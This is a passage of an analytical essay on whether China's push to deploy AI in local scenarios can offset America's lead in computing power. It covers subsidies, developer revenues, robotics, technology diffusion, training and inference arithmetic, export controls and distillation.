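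These targets address a complaint ministries made in 2022, that too few institutions would let AI companies in. But publishing an opportunity doesn't guarantee a customer. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, reports in *以场景之势 聚创新之力* (2026) that Nanjing had published more than 5,300 scenarios by the end of 2025 and had put 53 "key" ones into operation. Smaller projects may have gone ahead too, but the gap suggests that the number of published scenarios is a poor measure of use.

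CAICT also found that 38 per cent of urban digital scenarios focused on public services and 31 per cent on city governance. Examples include cameras that keep electric bikes out of lifts, alarms for elderly people living alone, and sensors that report a displaced manhole cover. CAICT defines these scenarios as those arising from the needs of city government and services, so the high public share results partly from this definition and does not mean that the state buys nearly 70 per cent of AI in China.

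The focus still does not fit well with advice from Zhu Keli, who heads the China Institute of New Economy. In Xinhua's *China Focus*, Zhu expects mining, energy, manufacturing and logistics to adopt AI first because its value there is easy to measure. For education, healthcare and public governance, Zhu recommends steady progress and warns against joining a rush. Cities have the most control over those services, and may be opening them to AI for that reason rather than because AI would pay best there.

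Whether this demand would last without the state depends on the kind of scenario. A fire warning system has no obvious private buyer, so a city that finds it useful will go on paying for it, as it does for street lights. Such demand is real but limited by the city's budget. It is harder to tell whether demand for commercial scenarios would last. Haidian, a technology district in Beijing, covers in advance up to 100 per cent of the cost of public projects and up to 30 per cent for important commercial ones, so companies pay most of the cost of commercial projects. In Wuxi, near Shanghai, city departments must set aside at least 30 per cent of their annual spending on goods for scenarios, regardless of how many they find worth buying.

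CAICT warns of scenarios that cities build but nobody uses. It recommends that cities pay by results, find income other than public money and close projects that perform badly. It says the search for a lasting way to run the scenarios is unfinished. Renewal rates after a subsidy ends would show how much of the demand lasts, but Chongqing's and Beijing's plans set no renewal targets.

### What the use earns

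Fortune, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in December 2026 that OpenAI was bringing in revenue at a rate of about $50 billion a year. That is more than a quarter of what officials say China's entire core AI industry, including chips and data centres, was worth in 2025.

Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent earn money from AI through cloud services, advertising and other products, so their income from models is difficult to isolate. The clearest figures come from Zhipu and MiniMax, two specialist Chinese developers that disclosed their accounts to investors before listing in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2024, Zhipu had revenue of 312 million yuan, about $43 million, and MiniMax had $30.5 million. OpenAI's reported revenue that year was $3.7 billion, about fifty times their combined total. All three companies have grown fast since then.

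MiniMax earned more than 70 per cent of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, largely from consumer apps. Zhipu depended more on work for institutions, and in the first half of 2025 about 85 per cent of its revenue came from installing models on customers' own systems. Each new installation takes engineers' time, so the cost per customer falls less with scale than it does for a shared online service.

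Low prices explain part of the revenue gap with OpenAI. In late 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, charged $0.28 per million input tokens and $0.42 per million output tokens, compared with $1.25 and $10 for OpenAI's GPT-5. If Chinese developers sold 200 trillion tokens a day at a hypothetical average of 1 yuan per million, they would take in 73 billion yuan a year, or about $11 billion. The country that processes the most tokens could therefore still earn much less than one American company. Tokens used by free chatbots bring in no direct revenue, and when a foreign company runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines, the developer may receive nothing.

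Even the favourable CCPIT article, which argues that markets deserve more attention than they get in Western commentary, says only that individuals pay for AI services directly "in some cases". Cheap AI benefits the people and companies that use it, and some of that benefit will appear as lower costs in other industries instead of revenue for developers. But China's market is much smaller than its population suggests when measured by what developers earn.

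### Factories, robots and vehicles

The doctrine is most convincing where AI controls a machine. Chinese factories installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, 54 per cent of the world total, according to *World Robotics 2025* by the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. That is well above China's share of world manufacturing, which is nearly a third. Chinese manufacturers supplied 57 per cent of those robots, up from about 28 per cent a decade earlier, and outsold foreign suppliers in China for the first time.

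This is close to what the home-market effect predicts for heavy machinery. The customers are also paying for equipment they expect to use for years. However, the federation counts any programmable arm that meets its definition, and a robot that repeats the same weld needs no AI. The figures show that Chinese industry readily adopts automation and that suppliers have grown up around it, but they are weaker evidence of how intelligent the machines are.

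Chinese developers have a better reason to value local workplaces when they build robots that must cope with changing surroundings. There is far less data on how to pick up an awkward parcel than there is published text for training language models. People's Daily describes a two-armed robot at a Beijing logistics site whose maker first trained its model on recordings of human workers, showing how they lifted and placed goods and what they did when something jammed. A country with many warehouses and factories can collect more of this data if their owners agree.

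Economic Daily reports that Chinese companies shipped more than 40,000 humanoid robots in the first half of 2026 and make more than 400 models, over half the world's total. Laboratories, exhibitions and training centres buy some of these robots, so the shipment figure does not measure how many do useful work.

AI has a clearer commercial purpose in mining. At the Dahongliutan lithium mine, high in the Kunlun mountains, staff in a control room watch more than 50 driverless trucks. Huawei software steers the trucks around tight bends and obstacles. This use fits the planning agency's preference for having AI do dangerous and tedious work.

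Ordinary cars offer a larger market. Horizon Robotics, a Chinese company that makes processors for driver assistance, has shipped more than 15 million of them, and carmakers have put them in more than 8 million vehicles. Selling at this scale also gives a company data, and People's Daily says that Chinese suppliers of such processors use feedback from real roads to improve their products.

A large car market does not guarantee a lead in driverless taxis. Baidu's Apollo Go, the largest Chinese service, said it gave up to 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025. Waymo, its American rival, was reportedly giving about 450,000 paid rides a week by that December. Each ride also brings in more money in America, where taxi fares are higher, though Chinese operators may find it easier to make the service cheap. The two companies work in very different markets, but their weekly rides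 were of the same order of magnitude, which suggests that technology and permission to operate matter at least as much as the number of potential passengers.

### Whether China spreads technology well

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has made the most developed argument for judging countries by how well they spread technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he distinguishes a country's ability to invent technologies from its ability to spread them through its economy, which he calls diffusion. He argues that technologies with uses in almost every industry, such as electricity or computing, raise national power mainly through diffusion. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States gained more from the period's new machinery because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers to use it.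 A century later, Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but American companies used computers more widely.

Ding agrees with the Chinese doctrine that using a technology matters more than being first, but he doubts that China is good at putting technology to use. In *The Diffusion Deficit in Scientific and Technological Power* (2023), he divided the indicators in an international innovation index into those that measure innovation and those that measure diffusion. China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and about 47th for diffusion. Ding argues that assessments based on patents, research spending and leading companies overestimate China, because technology spreads slowly to its other firms.

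The evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits Ding's argument about slow diffusion better for companies than for consumers. The share of people using generative AI rose from 36.5 per cent to more than 50 per cent in a year. Anyone who already owns a phone can easily start using a chatbot, but a manufacturer has to connect machines, organise its data and retrain staff. Only about one in ten of the larger manufacturers has used large models to change how it works. China has 15 leading smart factories and tens of thousands of basic ones, a contrast that also resembles the gap Ding describes. Other countries face similar trouble, though. 新华网's *AI应用加速渗透三大产业 场景与规模优势显现* (2026) cites McKinsey research which found that only about 20 per cent of industrial companies worldwide used AI at scale in their core business.

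Robots are the best counterexample to Ding's view. Chinese factories adopted them quickly, and buyers across many industries gave domestic suppliers their opportunity. Ding's ranking also covers technology in general and predates the AI+ initiative. It is too early to tell whether the initiative has changed the pace of adoption, because there is no consistent series of official figures from before and after August 2025.

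Chinese specialists describe obstacles much like those in Ding's theory. The 新华网 article reports that people who understand both AI and a particular industry are scarce, and that machines in the same factory often store data in incompatible formats. In China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026), Yang Chao, a researcher at the State Council's Development Research Center, says the main obstacles in manufacturing are cost, the variety of production scenarios, and strict requirements for data and reliability, rather than limits in the models.

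Officials count that variety as an advantage, and it does give developers more places to try AI. But it also means that a supplier that has built an inspection system for a steel mill may have to redo much of the work for a drug factory, so it has fewer customers to spread the cost across. The state is trying to reduce this problem through more than 30 pilot bases, which test solutions and turn them into standards that other companies can reuse.

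## How far computing power limits the advantage

Many American analysts reject the doctrine's premise. They think an AI model's ability depends mainly on the compute that goes into it, so the country with more and better chips will lead regardless of how many customers its rival has. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) argues that AI infrastructure will shape the global balance of power and that democracies have little time to pull ahead.

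On this view, a lead in computing power is self-reinforcing. A country with more chips can train larger models and run more experiments to find better methods. It can then serve more users, whose payments buy more chips. A large home market helps only at that last step, by providing revenue, and Chinese developers earn little from theirs.

### The arithmetic of training

A common rule of thumb gives the compute needed to train a language model:

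C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens would take about 5.4 × 10^24 operations.

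The belief that more compute produces better models grew out of research on scaling laws. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, found that a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, falls smoothly as developers add parameters, data and compute. Two years later Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that developers had been making models too large for their training data. With the same compute, a model of 70 billion parameters beat one of 280 billion because it had trained on far more text. Buying chips came to look like a fairly safe way to improve a model. But returns to compute diminish, as they do with data, and Hoffmann's team got its improvement from a better training method.

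### What wide use costs in chips

Running a finished model takes only about two operations per parameter for each token. Many models use a fraction of their parameters at a time, and only these active ones count. But a popular model handles far more text than it trained on. Suppose, as an illustration, that a country uses 100 trillion tokens a day on a model with 30 billion active parameters:

100 × 10^12 tokens × 30 × 10^9 parameters × 2 = 6 × 10^24 operations a day

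One day's use would therefore take slightly more compute than the whole training run above. Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of roughly 10^15 operations a second, but chips that answer requests spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for the next request. If they averaged 10 per cent of that peak, the country would need about 700,000 of them in service every day. Training the model over three months, at 40 per cent of peak, would take fewer than 2,000.

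The number of chips needed depends heavily on the assumptions. If chips ran at 30 per cent of their peak performance, about 230,000 would be enough, but a model with 100 billion active parameters would need 2.3 million chips running at 10 per cent. Either way, a large market raises the need for chips, even when users pay nothing. China's reported use is already in the hundreds of trillions of tokens a day.

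When a developer is short of chips, serving customers leaves less computing power for research. Justin Lin, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that meeting delivery demands consumed most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a massive amount of compute to the next generation of research. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of compute at Chinese labs, especially start-ups, to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, whereas Microsoft's capital spending on AI was about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

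### American and Chinese shares

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the chips and data behind AI, estimates that the United States has acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI compute since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China's share is about 10 per cent, according to the Taiwanese site yam News, which reported the estimates in October 2026. China has 18 per cent of the chips, but many of them are less powerful.

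Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* gives a lower figure for ownership. At the end of 2025, Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the compute in leading AI chips, less than any one of the largest American cloud companies, and their share had been falling. Other analysts put the American advantage at roughly seven to one, as Dan Wang does in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, or nine to one, as does Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*

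Smuggling makes all these estimates uncertain. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares the two countries' customs records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The research firm SemiAnalysis, whose much larger estimate is not limited to one route, calculates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have reached China (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). At an assumed 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be about a million chips.

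Even a million uncounted chips would add only about two percentage points to China's share of the world's AI compute. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that some 60 giant data centres, three of them in China, have capacity equal to about 12 million H100s, or 27 per cent of the world's AI compute, which implies a world total of about 44 million. On this rough estimate, a share of 5 to 10 per cent equals 2.2 to 4.4 million H100s. The 700,000 chips in the example above would take up between a sixth and a third of that capacity.

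Chinese factories cannot soon make up the difference. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, the figure could be around 1 per cent by 2028, because Nvidia's output is growing and export controls restrict the main ways in which Huawei could expand.

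The chip shortage weakens the hope that demand from applications will lead to breakthroughs in core technology. Chinese AI developers would buy more good chips if they could get them, so Huawei's main problem is production, which more demand cannot quickly fix.

### Export controls in late 2026

American policy on chip exports has both tightened and loosened within a year. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor to Chinese customers. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) reports his officials' argument that sales would increase American chipmakers' market share while preserving the American lead in hardware. TIME cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that the H200s in question numbered more than double the chips Chinese manufacturers were expected to make in 2026.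 Janet Egan, who helped produce the estimate, called limited access to advanced chips "the primary constraint on China's AI progress".

Chinese customs officials at first blocked the imports. If they meant to reserve customers for domestic chipmakers, they were using the size of the Chinese market to help one industry in a way that harmed another. A protected market gives Huawei the patient buyers that a young chip industry needs, but those buyers include the AI developers who are short of compute.

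Chinese companies had been able to use restricted chips without importing them by renting access to data centres in third countries. On 15 November 2026, BIS (2026), the US Commerce Department's export control office, released a rule to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. Chinese companies now need a licence to rent large blocks of restricted chips abroad, and those already renting them have until 17 February 2027 to get one or lose access. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for chip sales to five more countries.

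SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the rule. It expects Chinese labs to move training back to China and run more of their inference overseas. The effect on Chinese models will take longer to appear, because developers trained the current ones before the rule existed.

The controls are designed to keep China a generation behind in chip quality, but Phillips-Robins and Tan think they should instead protect the American lead in total compute. The inference arithmetic partly supports this view, because a country with enough older chips can still serve a very large number of users. The number of chips sold therefore matters as well as the chip model.

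### The claim that China already has the compute

Some Chinese researchers dispute that China is so far behind. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness*, write that China's position in AI computing is "not entirely subordinate", because it has 39 per cent of the world's capacity against 31 per cent for the United States. They also simulate the two economies and find that China could narrow the gap in output and possibly overtake the United States.

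Qian and Liu took the 39 per cent figure from a white paper by CAICT, the state research institute, not from their simulation, and do not explain how CAICT measured capacity. The figure is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's, though definitions can make a large difference, as China's 18 per cent share of chips and 10 per cent share of compute show. The white paper also predates much of the recent American construction. Qian and Liu themselves describe American computing infrastructure as far more extensive, and recommend that China invest in overcoming its "computational bottlenecks".

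Their simulation is more interesting than the borrowed figure, because it makes the case for scale explicit. In the version most favourable to China, AI agents work independently of people, and AI output depends on how many agents there are and on the share of national resources devoted to AI:

AI output = φ × A^α × [ωR(1 + δs)]^(1−α)

Here φ is the efficiency of AI production, A the number of agents, R total resources, ω the share of those resources that goes to AI, s the maturity of the technology and δ the gain from that maturity. The exponent α is about 0.59. Chinese output grows faster because China starts with 150 million agents, compared with 45 million in the United States, and adds more each year.

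Much of the simulation's result depends on two assumptions. The first is that agents multiply at a fixed rate whether or not there are chips to run them, so the model leaves out the disputed constraint, computing power. The second is that the share ω is 0.15 for both countries in the comparison where China catches up, although Qian and Liu estimate it at 0.05 for China and 0.15 for the United States. By their formula, tripling ω raises China's AI output by about 58 per cent. When they restore the different shares and add network effects, the proportional gain from those effects is larger for the United States throughout. The simulation therefore gives little reason to think that scale can replace computing power.

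### Why the models are closer than the chips

The stronger argument against the compute-centred view is that China's models are close to America's even though it has only a seventh or a ninth as many chips. Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months, and Brookings at "several months or more". Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably the best open-weight model from any country, according to Chris McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*. Moonshot says it is comparable to the best American models.

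More efficient algorithms explain part of this. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites a finding that the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months between 2012 and 2022. At that rate, a developer with a seventh of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 25 months, and one with a ninth in about 29. The real gap is much shorter, so either language models have gained efficiency faster than that or other factors have helped Chinese developers too.

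National totals of computing power are a poor guide to whether a country can train a single model. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that export controls affect a whole AI ecosystem more than any individual training run. Even a run a hundred times larger than the one above would occupy only about 170,000 chips for three months, if a single Chinese developer could assemble that many. The shortage would do more to limit the number of experiments, competing labs and users that the remaining chips could support.

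Open-weight models also help China's computing power go further. When a foreign company runs Kimi on its own machines, as Cursor does with a version of it, China gains a user without supplying the computing power. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several prominent American developers doing the same. But the companies with the most chips are equally free to build on Chinese work.

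China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to find power for new data centres and to run larger numbers of inefficient chips. But the benefit of cheap electricity is limited because chips cost much more than the power they use. In an invented but plausible example, a chip that cost $30,000 and lasted four years would cost $7,500 a year to buy. If it drew 1.4 kilowatts all year, electricity that was 4 cents a kilowatt-hour cheaper would save about $500 a year.

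### Distillation

The most disputed explanation is distillation, training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), published by AsiaOne. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train a version of Qwen. Alibaba's own researchers used OpenAI models to write training material in languages other than Chinese.

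Distillation appeals to developers who are short of compute, a former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, because the American model answers a hard question once and the Chinese team can reuse the answer repeatedly. If the resulting model is smaller, it also takes less compute to run. In the inference example, cutting the active parameters from 30 billion to 3 billion would reduce the number of chips needed from 700,000 to 70,000. Chinese officials encourage distillation partly because it makes AI cheaper to install in factories.

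It is unclear how much of China's progress distillation explains. An American official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Both sides have an interest in their answer, and the documents show that distillation is common but do not measure its effect. Distillation can more easily explain how a developer catches up than how it would overtake, since it requires a better model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers similarly warned that relying on distillation too much could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs.

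If the American official is right, better defences against distillation should widen the gap. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures that could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. A nine-month gap would still be within Wang's range, so it would not be a collapse.

### Who gains from efficiency

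Falling costs give supporters of the doctrine only partial grounds for arguing that compute will matter less, as Pilz and colleagues show. They write a model's performance as p = f(i), where i is the money spent on training compute and f improves over time as chips and algorithms get better. An improvement in f has an access effect, because a developer can reach a given performance for less money. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The same improvement also has a performance effect, because developers who keep spending the larger sum get a better model than before, so the leader stays ahead even as everyone advances.

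The exception is a task where performance has a ceiling. Once a program reads handwritten digits with more than 99 per cent accuracy, more computing power barely improves it, and followers catch up. This has probably made China's record on some tests look better than it is. Qian and Liu report that the American lead on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams, fell from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later, but the lead on MMMU, which includes images, was still 8.1 points.

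Performance ceilings are also the best argument for the official emphasis on application scenarios. Once a camera system detects cracks in steel accurately enough, a model six months newer may find no more of them. For work like this, a country with many factories and adequate models may gain more than one with the best model and fewer places to use it. Pilz and colleagues add that the opposite holds where AI systems compete directly, as in financial trading, because a system with a small lead can take most of the reward.

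### If AI speeds up AI research

The balance could shift if AI systems do more of the research that improves AI. Parrack argues that more compute would then speed up research, because a country with nine times the chips could run more AI systems as researchers and more experiments at once. The pace might not rise in proportion to compute. If it rose with the square root, to take an arbitrary case, nine times the compute would triple the pace. Even then, a lead of a few months would keep growing. Pilz and colleagues raised the same possibility in 2023, and noted that leading companies had already become reluctant to publish their methods, which weakens the access effect.

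If AI-run research speeds up progress, it will favour the country with the most compute, and the gap between American and Chinese models should widen. If progress still depends on human ideas, Chinese developers can pick up many of them from papers, open models and researchers who change jobs. They could then stay within months of the leaders, and the number of places to use AI would matter more.

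The most convincing evidence that wide use directly improves AI would come from robotics, if robots that learned in Chinese warehouses outperformed those from companies with more chips but fewer sites. Extra computing power cannot speed up a robot's practice at lifting real parcels, though it can replace some of that practice with simulation.
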